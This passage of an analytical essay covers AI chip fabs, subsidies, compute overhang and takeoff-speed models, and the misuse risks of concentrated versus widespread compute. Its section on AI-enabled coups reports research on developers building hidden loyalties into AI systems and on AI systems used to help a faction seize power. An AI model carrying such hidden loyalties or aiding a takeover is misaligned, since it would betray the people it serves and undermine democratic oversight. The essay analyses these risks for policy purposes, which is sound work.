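| Samsung Taylor, Texas | Second half of 2024 | 2026 (target set in 2025) | 2 nm (planned: 4 nm) | $4.7 billion |
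| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2027 | 2027 | 2 nm | About ¥1.7 trillion by 2025 |

Kumamoto's first fab is the clearest example of one built on schedule. Construction started in April 2022, and production began 32 months later, about ten months faster than in Arizona. The fab uses older processes that TSMC knew well, has a planned capacity of 55,000 wafers a month, and had the support of Sony, a large local customer. But opening on time didn't guarantee orders. Wei said in July 2026 that demand for most older kinds of chip was "not that strong", and TSMC is putting more of the plant's capacity into image sensors.

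Work on the second Kumamoto fab started late. Wei blamed traffic around the first one, which had become so bad that local people complained. TSMC has since changed the planned process to 3 nm, so the second fab will be able to make processors for AI accelerators when it opens. Changing the process after construction has begun costs money, but probably less than opening on time with the wrong one.

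TSMC is building a plant in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which want chips for cars and industrial equipment. It is designed to process 40,000 wafers a month, and the German government is paying about half of the €10 billion cost. The plant will make Europe's carmakers less vulnerable to a chip shortage like the one in 2021, but it won't be able to make advanced AI processors.

Samsung announced its plant in Taylor, Texas, in 2021 as a $17 billion fab that would open in the second half of 2024. It put up the building but then ran into the problem TSMC had feared, and delayed installing the machines because it had too few customers. The location had little to do with the delay. The American government reduced its planned grant from $6.4 billion to $4.7 billion when Samsung scaled back its investment. In July 2025, Tesla signed the $16.5 billion contract for its AI6 chip. That order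 gave the plant a large customer and did more for the project than the government's grant.

Rapidus is the most ambitious of these companies because it set out to make 2 nm chips without ever having made a chip. Japanese firms founded it in 2022, and it uses technology from IBM. It produced its first working test transistors on schedule in July 2025, though these are little guide to yield. It aims for volume production in its 2027 financial year. The company expects to need about ¥5 trillion, and private investors had contributed only a small fraction of that by 2025. Rapidus will be a good test of Musk's belief that a newcomer can move faster than the established manufacturers.

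### What the subsidies have achieved

A construction grant lowers the capital cost of every wafer. If a government pays 40 percent of the $20 billion fab, the owner has $12 billion to recover. At 60 percent utilisation, that comes to $16,700 a wafer, the same capital cost as in an unsubsidised fab running at full capacity. A large grant can therefore make up for a lot of idle capacity, but it doesn't bring in customers.

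The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for incentives to build and equip plants. In February 2024 the Commerce Department set a goal of making about 20 percent of the world's leading-edge logic chips in the United States by 2030. Whether the country meets that goal will depend on how "leading-edge" is defined. ITRI forecasts that the American share will pass 20 percent for processes of 16 nm and below, but will probably fall a few points short for 2 to 6 nm, which is closer to what AI needs. The fabs planned under TSMC's latest $100 billion investment are unlikely to add to that share by 2030.

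It's also unclear how much of this the grants caused. TSMC chose Arizona two years before the law passed. Its $6.6 billion grant covers about a tenth of the $65 billion plan it was meant to support, and TSMC has since promised another $200 billion. The tax credit for chip plants, which Congress raised from 25 to 35 percent of eligible investment in 2025, is probably worth more to TSMC than the grant. TSMC says its large American customers want local production, and Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday* notes that Donald Trump has pressed Taiwan to move chipmaking off the island. Still, TSMC has told Texas officials that a property tax reduction would decide whether it builds a planned $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County.

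Grants have not prevented long delays elsewhere. Intel received the largest award under the law but has moved the opening of its first Ohio fab from 2025 to 2030 or 2031, mainly because it lacked customers and cash.

The European Chips Act of 2023 aimed to help raise the EU's share of the world chip market by value to 20 percent by 2030. The European Court of Auditors concluded in April 2025 that this was very unlikely. The European Commission's own forecast for 2030 was 11.7 percent, up from 9.8 percent in 2022. The auditors calculated that the EU would have to roughly quadruple its production capacity to reach the target, because it would need to double its share of a market that was expected to double in size.

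The auditors found that money was part of the problem. Of the €86 billion that the Chips Act was expected to mobilise by 2030, the Commission was responsible for only €4.5 billion, or 5 percent. The rest depended on national governments and companies, and the Commission had no power to coordinate them. For comparison, the world's leading manufacturers had budgeted €405 billion for investment in 2020 to 2023 alone. The auditors also mentioned expensive energy and a shortage of skilled workers.

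They also warned that so much of the money went to a few large projects that one cancellation could disrupt the whole programme. Three months later, Intel cancelled its €30 billion site in Magdeburg, for which Germany had promised €9.9 billion. It would have been the EU's most advanced chip plant.

The cases suggest that public money works best when a manufacturer already has a proven process and customers nearby, as in Kumamoto and Phoenix. The projects in Ohio, Magdeburg and Taylor lacked customers, which governments couldn't supply.

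### Dozens of fabs at once

The extra cost of production abroad is not a good reason to reject a global network. A processor made abroad would cost 5 to 20 percent more, but it is a small part of the finished accelerator, so the accelerator's price would rise by only a few percent. AI companies can afford that if they want the insurance a global network provides.

Labor is a harder limit. TSMC expects its first three Arizona fabs to create 6,000 direct jobs, and at 2,000 per fab, 36 fabs would need 72,000 people, not far below the number TSMC employed worldwide in 2024. Many of them would need years of experience with a process that only a few companies run. Between 12,000 and 15,000 builders are working on the Arizona expansion, so building six such campuses at once would take 72,000 to 90,000. A country can train electricians and pipefitters, but they would still lack experience building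 fabs, and a shortage of workers with that experience caused TSMC's first delay.

Building in many countries at once would also waste much of what the industry learns from each fab. Phoenix's later fabs are benefiting from the first one's mistakes. If manufacturers built first fabs in a dozen countries, each team would face different permits, unions and chemical suppliers, and several would probably repeat Phoenix's 2023 delays. Building several fabs in each of three or four regions would provide most of the protection against disasters and let manufacturers move experienced staff from one plant to the next.

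The plants would also compete with each other for orders. In Taylor, Samsung had a building, a subsidy and decades of experience, and still had to wait for one big customer. If 36 fabs opened within two or three years, several would very likely have to wait for customers too, even if AI kept growing quickly. Building 36 fabs is plausible if they are built in phases over ten to fifteen years and buyers guarantee most of each fab's capacity before construction. TSMC is already building at close to that pace. But most of the fabs would then open in the 2030s, too late to do much about the shortage that Altman wanted to prevent.

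## Would more compute make the arrival of advanced AI safer or more dangerous?

Faster growth in compute would probably make the arrival of advanced AI more dangerous, because it would leave less time between the first systems that match people and much more capable ones. The size of this effect depends on whether AI systems that do AI research need many more chips to make progress, and estimates of that vary widely. Plentiful compute also has benefits, some of which could improve safety, but they depend on what companies do with the chips.

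OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Takeoff speed is how quickly the first AGI leads to far more powerful systems. A compute overhang is existing compute beyond what an AI system needs. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 accelerators and discovers how to run an AGI on 1,000 of them. The developer could start 100 copies the same day, or train a larger version without waiting for new chips.

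### Altman's argument and Lovely's objection

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, Altman argued that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, because researchers can learn from each system before the next one arrives and institutions have time to adapt. He thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. He expected developing AGI early to help make the takeoff slower, because developers would find it easier to coordinate and there would be "less of a compute overhang".

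Chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year. If AGI arrives while it still takes nearly all the compute a developer can assemble, the developer has to wait for more chips before scaling it up much further. If AGI is delayed by ten years, the same system might run on a small cluster, and a developer could scale it up almost at once.

A year later, after reports that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars for chips, the journalist Garrison Lovely used this argument against him in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. Lovely agreed that a shortage of compute could slow a takeoff, but argued that a huge programme of new fabs would remove the shortage and enlarge the overhang that Altman had said he wanted to avoid. Cheaper compute, he wrote, speeds things up "without any necessary increase in understanding".

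Some readers who discussed the article online defended the plan. One argued that the danger comes from chips that pile up before anyone knows how to use them for advanced AI. If each new accelerator goes straight into an AI cluster, developers see what every increase in scale does and may discover problems early. The same reader expected specialised chips to reduce the danger, since they might not run a very different future AI design. This second argument is weaker, because Jalapeño and other inference chips already run models their designers hadn't planned for, and an AGI might well resemble today's models.

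Another reader argued that AGI would be less dangerous if most people already had capable AI. Companies, for example, would have used weaker systems to find and fix security flaws, so the first AGI would have fewer easy ways to gain power. Giving most people access to those weaker systems takes a lot of chips.

A critic of the plan answered with two thought experiments. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow with an extremely fast takeoff, so speeding everything up can't always make takeoff slower. If everyone slept for 20 years and then carried on as before, AGI would come later but takeoff would be no faster. The effect of a speed-up on takeoff therefore depends on which input is scarcest when AGI arrives. If that input is compute, someone who wants a slow takeoff should welcome faster progress in almost anything except chip production.

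The Decoder reports that OpenAI has since stopped expecting AGI to arrive in one dramatic breakthrough and now describes a continuous process of small improvements. That makes a sudden jump seem less likely, but it doesn't answer Lovely's objection, because more chips could still make a continuous process faster. Altman's more recent idea of robot-built chip factories would remove the limit on compute far more thoroughly than the fabs Lovely objected to.

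### Testing the two arguments with a simple model

Suppose that an AGI needs 1,000 times as much compute as developers have today, and that better algorithms cut the need threefold each year. Researchers combine the two kinds of progress in a measure called effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the stock of chips grows by a factor $c$ each year, then

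$$\text{growth in effective compute after } t \text{ years} = (3c)^t$$

If the stock doubles every year, effective compute grows sixfold a year and reaches 1,000 times today's level after about 3.9 years. If the stock quadruples every year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and reaches that level after about 2.8 years.

The model also gives a rough measure of takeoff speed, the time it takes to increase effective compute another hundredfold. The last two rows of the table cover the case where AGI also needs one new idea, which researchers find only after four or five years. They show how much more effective compute there is by then than the system needs.

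| | Chip stock doubles yearly | Chip stock quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Enough compute for AGI after | 3.9 years | 2.8 years |
| Next hundredfold increase takes | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Overhang if the idea takes 4 years | 1.3 times the need | 21 times the need |
| Overhang if the idea takes 5 years | 7.8 times the need | 249 times the need |

Altman's argument holds within each column. Finding the idea a year sooner makes the overhang six times smaller if the stock doubles yearly, and twelve times smaller if it quadruples. Lovely objects to moving from the left column to the right, which makes the overhang much larger and the takeoff faster. Both men can be right, but Altman's reasoning supports faster research on existing chips and does not support building more fabs.

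The timing of new fabs further weakens Altman's argument, because they would add few chips before 2030. Suppose the stock of chips doubles yearly for three years and then quadruples yearly. AGI would arrive after 3.6 years, just three months earlier than without the fabs, but the takeoff would still be shorter because the next hundredfold increase would take only 1.9 years.

The doubling and quadrupling are only examples. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and another that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At those rates, the AGI in the example would arrive after three years. New fabs might only keep the stock growing at its present rate, which becomes harder as the stock gets larger. The choice may therefore be between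 steady growth and a slowdown in the 2030s.

The model assumes that one developer could use all the compute and that AGI arrives at a sharp threshold, though the real transition may be gradual. It also assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate however many chips there are, but researchers need chips for experiments, so more compute probably makes algorithms improve faster. Its biggest omission is the possibility that AI systems will do much of the research themselves, in which case algorithms could improve far more than threefold a year.

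### Does AI research done by AI need more chips?

If AI systems can improve their own algorithms fast enough, progress could accelerate without any new hardware, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The main objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas in experiments, so even a million automated researchers would achieve little if they had to share a limited supply of chips.

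Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing chips. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits how much research can be done, however many researchers there are, and at 0 extra researchers add nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies can easily replace staff with chips, they should have responded by using far more compute per employee:

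$$\ln\frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{staff}} = \sigma \ln\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}} + \text{constant}$$

This gave a $\sigma$ of 2.58. At that value, a company whose staff became twice as expensive relative to compute would use about six times as much compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute got cheaper. In this version, the estimate of $\sigma$ fell to -0.10, which is not statistically distinguishable from 0.

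The first result makes a software explosion possible and the second nearly rules it out. There are too few observations (27) to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The definitions may differ, and the estimates wouldn't be affected if the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year. But if the true ratio changed over time, both values of $\sigma$ could be badly wrong.

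Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, approaches the question through the ceiling. If researchers and compute have equal weight and the amount of compute is fixed, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could speed up progress by a factor of at most

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

An estimate for American manufacturing puts $\sigma$ at 0.7, which would limit the speed-up to about fivefold. Davidson thinks that is implausibly low for AI, because manufacturing studies measure the effect of adding workers, while an AI that improves itself would also supply smarter and faster ones. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. He expects $\sigma$ to be between about 0.83 and 1, so progress could speed up at least 30-fold before a lack of compute prevented further acceleration.

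Davidson also responds to the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model. Training runs grew faster than the world's compute over the past decade, so the world had enough compute for fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that researchers learn a lot from small experiments. It is weaker evidence about a takeoff, because total compute grew quickly throughout that decade.

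He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware, though he calls these numbers very tentative. Ho and Whitfill (2025) are more sceptical in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They attribute about two thirds of research output to compute, so adding researchers without adding compute brings about a third of the gain from adding both. That would make each round of improvement smaller than the last.

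Two papers from autumn 2026 use newer data. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. They calculate that one more point on the index takes roughly 15 percent more effective compute, so each point has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive to make up for the extra compute the next one needs. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points the index had gained since early 2025, that comes to about 9 percent a point.

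By this estimate, AI research was not yet self-accelerating. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. If so, the true return is even further below 15 percent. But they also think the return is rising, so an average over 16 points could be lower than the return for the latest ones. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

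According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), an intelligence explosion requires both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it gets from each chip to increase fast enough. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published range of estimates, and 49 percent produced an explosion. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for training and experiments, so fewer simulations would probably produce an explosion if compute for either were scarce.

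These estimates suggest that a software explosion is possible but far from certain. If compute limits research, the supply of chips sets the speed of takeoff, and new fabs would make it faster. If it doesn't, takeoff could happen on chips that companies already own, and fabs that open in the 2030s would matter much less. In either case, there is no reason to expect more chips to slow takeoff.

By easing chip shortages, a large network of fabs could also speed up a feedback loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in one of their models and assume that the stock of compute grows in proportion to what companies earn. When suppliers have sold out, as HBM makers had in 2026, that assumption fails and the loop slows, because some of the extra money only raises prices.

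### The case for abundance

People might want other things from AI besides a slower takeoff. Altman also argued in 2023 that wide access would bring more benefits and better research, and would decentralise power. If chips are so scarce that few people can afford advanced AI, most of the world gets little from it.

If AI speeds up medicine, delaying it also means that more people die. Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI would prevent 20 million deaths a year. Bringing it forward by a year would then save 20 million people. But with 8 billion people alive, raising the chance that AI kills everyone by a quarter of a percentage point would cause just as many deaths on average. Someone who cares only about people alive today could reasonably favour speed if they thought the added risk was smaller than that. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept much less risk.

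More compute could make AI safer by giving safety researchers more to work with. OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from its most capable models, and testing such models takes a lot of chips. When chips are scarce, safety teams have to compete for them with products that earn money. But Altman wrote that safety has to progress faster relative to capability, and more chips don't ensure that. If a company gives a tenth of its compute to safety, doubling its supply doubles the compute for safety and for everything else, so the ratio stays at one to nine. A rule that reserved a fifth of the existing chips for safety would give researchers just as much extra compute without speeding up the company's other work.

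The last argument is that plentiful chips would give companies and countries less to fight over. In a shortage, one buyer's order can leave another with nothing, so buyers hoard and governments have more reason to restrict exports. New fabs would ease this conflict but do little to reduce the desire to be ahead. Doubling everyone's chips would leave the same developer in the lead while making every competing system more powerful.

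The arguments that more compute would bring broad benefits are stronger than the arguments that it would improve safety. Cheaper computing would very likely help many people, but any safety gains would depend on decisions that companies could already make with the chips they have.

### Pausing training while fabs keep running

OpenAI temporarily halted some of its training in 2026. Fabs would normally keep running through such a pause because of their high fixed costs. The next table shows how much compute would build up during a general pause in training if the stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year. The last column also assumes that researchers keep improving their algorithms threefold a year through small experiments.

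| Length of pause | Growth in chip stock | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 5% | 9% |
| Six months | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 9.9 times |
| Two years | 11 times | 98 times |

A pause of a few weeks hardly matters, but after a year-long pause a developer could move straight to a model trained with ten times the effective compute of its last one. Without the pause, it would have reached that scale in several smaller steps, and researchers could have seen how the models changed at each one. Safety researchers would gain an extra year with current models but lose experience with the ones in between.

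During a pause, companies would use most of the chips to serve customers with existing models, and would have to give up some of that income to start a huge training run. A long pause might also reduce orders for new chips, since investors pay for much of the construction in the hope of better models. Both effects would make the jump smaller than the one in the table.

If only one company pauses while chips are scarce, its rivals can buy the chips it doesn't buy, so the company loses ground and training worldwide may slow very little. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that people decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems", even though AI agents now do much of the research work.

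Developers could avoid a sudden jump by restarting gradually. Altman suggested in 2023 that the most advanced projects might agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows. If developers let the size of training runs double every six months after a one-year pause, they would take about ten months to use the 3.3-fold increase in chips. A fixed cap on the size of training runs would become riskier the longer it lasted. Even if the stock of chips only doubled each year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, and anyone who broke the cap could get far ahead of everyone else.

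Slower growth in chip production would make any pause easier to end safely. If the stock of chips doubled every year, the gradual restart after a one-year pause would take six months. A pause planned for several years would probably need some agreement on production as well as training. The owners of a large new network of fabs would have a strong reason to oppose such a pause, because they would have huge fixed costs to recover.

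## Is misuse likelier when few control AI chips, or when many can get them?

Misuse that requires an advantage over everyone else, such as cutting off a rival or seizing a government, is more likely when few people control AI chips. Making a biological weapon with an AI's help requires only a system that is good enough, so that danger grows as more people get access. Among those who would misuse AI, more fabs would mainly help states and well-funded organisations, because small groups need so few chips that they can already get them.

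Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate several possible futures in much this way. They give a US national project to gain control of AI worldwide a low risk of misuse by malicious outsiders but a high risk of a lasting bad outcome such as a global dictatorship. They give continued light regulation of private AI companies a high risk of misuse and a medium risk of dictatorship. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development. The two futures also differ in many ways besides how many people hold chips.

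### Cutting off a rival

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how a state can use ordinary trade against others. Companies tend to choose the supplier or network that others already use, because it is cheaper or more useful, so most business passes through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch who deals with whom (the "panopticon effect") or order the hub to stop serving someone (the "chokepoint effect").

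Finance is one of Farrell and Newman's main cases. In May 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, even those with no presence in America. The penalties hurt largely because so much of the world's finance depends on the United States. But a state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies to use it. Farrell and Newman argue that in internet communications, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

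For chips, the United States has those institutions and has used them against China since 2022. Vipra and Myers West (2023), in *Computational Power and AI*, a report for the AI Now Institute, point out that such controls also reach fabs already running. Under Dutch rules, ASML needed government approval to repair certain machines in China or supply parts for them. China has used the same kind of power in the other direction by restricting exports of gallium and Nexperia's chips, so the danger of states cutting off supplies has already been observed.

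A company can also cut off its competitors, which economists call foreclosure. Akimitsu describes it as the way a concentrated supplier exercises power over everyone who needs its product. For example, a cloud company that sells its own AI services could reserve scarce chips for those services and leave a competing developer waiting. Microsoft was reportedly rationing access to its AI hardware in 2023, according to Vipra and Myers West. This shows that a cloud company can decide who gets compute in a shortage, but not that Microsoft used this power to harm a rival. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a refusal was meant to harm a competitor, because a company that has sold out has a legitimate reason to turn any customer away.

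More fabs would make foreclosure harder by giving the rejected developer other suppliers. They would do less to stop states from cutting off other countries' access to chips. Farrell and Newman say their theory is unlikely to apply to commodities with many suppliers, so a country that could buy similar chips from ten independent companies under ten governments would be hard to cut off. Ten fabs would not create that kind of market if they all needed machines from one company, ASML.

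Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom Farrell and Newman criticise, expected such imbalances to correct themselves, arguing that dependence usually runs in both directions and that new hubs appear over time. China's retaliation over Nexperia supports the claim that dependence is mutual. TSMC's growing share of the foundry market is evidence, so far, against the claim about new hubs, and fits Farrell and Newman's view that centralised networks reinforce themselves for years.

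### Using AI to seize power

Someone who wants to take over a country normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that others use. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and use it to gain enough power for a coup.

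According to Forethought's report summary *AI-enabled coups*, the people most likely to plot a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and even established democracies are at risk.

Chip supply mostly affects exclusive access to the best AI systems. Davidson and colleagues distinguish between one AI project pulling ahead of the others and a few people controlling access within the leading project. New fabs could help other projects keep up with the leader, but they wouldn't stop a faction inside the leading company from keeping the best system for itself.

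Spreading chips protects people only if comparable models spread too. Suppose each copy of an AI system needs 10 accelerators, so a developer with a million accelerators can run 100,000 copies and a rival with 200,000 can run 20,000. If their systems are equally good, the rival's 20,000 copies might still be enough to notice a plot by the larger developer and resist it. If only the larger developer has a system that capable, 1,000 copies might be enough for the plot to succeed, and the rival's chips would be of little use.

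Nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind, and it would take AI systems better than top experts in several fields, so the danger remains conjecture. Each step follows reasonably from the one before, but it's hard to say how likely the whole sequence is. A plotter would also have to seize physical sites such as barracks, broadcasters and power stations, and other people would have time to react.

Spreading powerful AI widely could also make some coups easier. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues this about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The post predicts that rival companies, and later open models, will match those abilities, so fewer conspirators could disrupt a country's digital systems at the right moment. This worry is reasonable for attempts to seize power, but a small group that can cause a blackout still can't govern,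 and it has no special means of holding on to power if many others have the same tools.

A milder form of this danger already exists. Akimitsu cites research by the economist Luigi Zingales on how market power gives companies the means and motive to gain political influence, which they can use to protect their market power. AI companies lobby against regulation, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites a documented case in which one apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. Lobbying is legal and most industries do it, so it is far from a coup, but it could weaken the rules meant to prevent one.

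### Countries without compute of their own

A country can have AI data centres on its soil but be unable to use them without foreign companies. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) therefore examines how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the accelerators' suppliers. It covers nine cloud providers that together have about 70 percent of the world market.

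ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine providers had 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres, and that 132 of them had AI accelerators. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, of which 24 had hardware for training AI. That leaves roughly 160 of the United Nations' 193 members without accelerators from these providers.

The count leaves out smaller cloud companies and private data centres, so some of the 160 countries probably do have AI chips. But it also counts a region with a few hundred accelerators the same as one with a hundred thousand, which hides much of the inequality.

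Unequal access isn't itself misuse. A developer in a country without accelerators can usually rent them abroad, but only while the cloud company and its government allow it. This dependence lets other states cut the country off. It also exposes the country's data, because American and Chinese laws let each government demand data from its own companies even when they store it abroad.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell products that they promise will make countries more independent, often under the name of "sovereign" AI. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products increase domestic control over computing and data, but often change what a country depends on instead of ending its dependence. For example, a government may stop depending on a foreign data centre and start depending on a foreign company for chips and software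 updates.

Public spending has been too small to change this. Vipra and Myers West compared government programmes worth hundreds of millions of dollars with the $35 billion that Amazon had announced for data centres in Virginia alone. Britain's plan to spend £100 million on compute was less than half a percent of that. They also warned that access schemes don't change who owns the hardware. The original plan for an American national AI research resource, for example, would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the big cloud companies.

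A local fab wouldn't solve the problem either. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but most of them go to a few American companies. A poor country that hosted a fab would still have to outbid those companies for the fab's chips and then pay for data centres. If building more fabs worldwide lowered the price of AI chips, that would help the country more than having one fab at home.

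### Buying chips, renting them and downloading a model

Open access to AI can mean several things, and they give outsiders different chances to prevent misuse.

| Way to get computing or AI | What a misuser needs | Who can refuse at the start | Who can stop it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy chips | The full price, a building and electricity | The seller | Mainly the government where the chips are |
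| Rent chips from a cloud company | Payment for the time used | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| Run a downloaded model | The model's files and a few chips | Nobody, once the files are public | Whoever controls the chips |

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so people can download it. ChatGPT users send each request to OpenAI, which can refuse it or close the account. The developer of an open-weight model never sees the requests.

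The argument in Barnett's paper depends on a model needing much less computing to run than to train. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a few can then run it. He notes that the files of the best open models take up around a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). Each of Nvidia's B300 accelerators has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four can hold such a model, and a server with eight also has room for the working memory the model needs to answer questions. Barnett is right about this difference, although a company that serves millions of people needs many such servers.

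This makes open models the easiest route to misuse for a small group, which doesn't have to train anything and can rent or buy a single server without attracting attention. Barnett and Scher expect the present course of AI development to lead to the open release of highly capable models. They think this would drastically increase the danger from malicious actors, for example by helping them make biological weapons.

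The size of the files is good evidence that such groups could run the best open models. It doesn't show how many have tried to misuse one, or whether the model gave them abilities they couldn't have got from a textbook or search engine. To measure what a model adds, researchers would have to compare people attempting the same harmful task with and without it. Barnett and Scher's warning is about models more capable than those of 2025, so a lack of serious harm from the older ones wouldn't refute it.

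Once a dangerous model is public, nobody can reliably recall it. A government could find some of the copies, but it couldn't show that it had found them all. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and the wide distribution of hardware difficult to reverse. This suggests a developer's decision to publish a model's weights matters more for misuse by small groups than a decision to build another fab.

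### Which misusers would more fabs help?

Suppose an accelerator costs $4 an hour to rent and new fabs cut the price to $2. Both prices are invented, and the training costs in the next table leave out staff and experiments.

| Use | Cost at $4 an hour | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Run a downloaded model on 8 accelerators for a year | $280,000 | $140,000 |
| Train a model on 50,000 accelerators for 100 days | $480 million | $240 million |

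A terrorist group with $1 million a year can run three servers before the price falls and seven afterwards, but it can't afford the training run in either case. An organisation with $300 million can afford to train its own model only after the price falls. More fabs would therefore give the most important new ability to medium-sized states and very well-funded groups, which could train a model without the refusals that companies build into theirs, or one specifically for weapons research or surveillance.

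Small groups would also gain something, because some kinds of misuse grow with the number of chips. A group with seven servers can write more fraudulent messages, or search more software for weaknesses, than a group with three. But one server is enough to answer a single dangerous question, so a group that wants only that answer would gain almost nothing from having more.

Better algorithms could eventually put training within reach of smaller groups. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take 1,000 chips after about four years at the slower rate, or just over one year at the faster rate:

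$$\frac{\ln(100{,}000 / 1{,}000)}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years} \qquad \frac{\ln(100{,}000 / 1{,}000)}{\ln 60} \approx 1.1 \text{ years}$$

If the price of chips halved, a group could buy twice as many. By the same formula, it would reach any given level of ability seven or eight months sooner at the slower rate, and two months sooner at the faster one. New fabs would bring the danger sooner, but algorithmic progress would matter much more, so slower chip production can't by itself keep a dangerous ability out of reach for long.

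Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised models trained with little compute can have dangerous abilities, and that controls on large amounts of compute would miss them. More fabs would hardly affect this risk, since almost any determined buyer can already get a few hundred chips.

### Can the holders of chips screen their customers?

The best safety argument for concentrating AI chips in a few companies is that those companies can check who wants to use them. A cloud company knows who pays and how many chips they use, and it can refuse a suspicious customer or end the contract. Barnett recommends that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and promote cloud access instead, so that many people can use chips that stay in a few large data centres.

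Checking every customer would be difficult. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, of whom 100 are dangerous, and its screening catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also flags 1 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 90 dangerous customers and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged customers would be dangerous. Investigating them all would be expensive and would drive many honest customers away.

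Checking only the largest customers is more practical. If 500 customers rent enough accelerators to train a powerful model and one of them is dangerous, the same test flags about six. The company could investigate those six in detail, or even all 500. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls, partly to protect privacy.

This works well against the misusers whom more fabs would help most, those training large models, because they need to place large orders. It works less well against a state that can rent chips through several companies or build its own data centres, and hardly at all against a small group running an open model on one server. It also can't stop the owner of the chips from misusing them.

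Whoever screens chip buyers could abuse that power. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed that only firms able to demonstrate safe and ethical use should be allowed to buy chips. A company or government that decides who counts as safe could exclude a competitor or a critic. Vipra and Myers West, who report the proposal, argue that such measures need careful design because groups with very different aims want to use control of compute to pursue them.

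To prevent misuse by outsiders, Barnett wants most people to rent chips from a few large, easily tracked owners. Vipra and Myers West object that start-ups already have to rely on such owners, and that the cloud companies try to lock customers in. Both positions are reasonable, and they differ mainly over whether customers or owners are the greater danger. Governments could reduce the conflict by legally requiring cloud companies to treat customers equally, as Vipra and Myers West say governments have done with other monopolies over critical infrastructure. A cloud company could then turn a customer away for a stated safety reason but not for competing with it.

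### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

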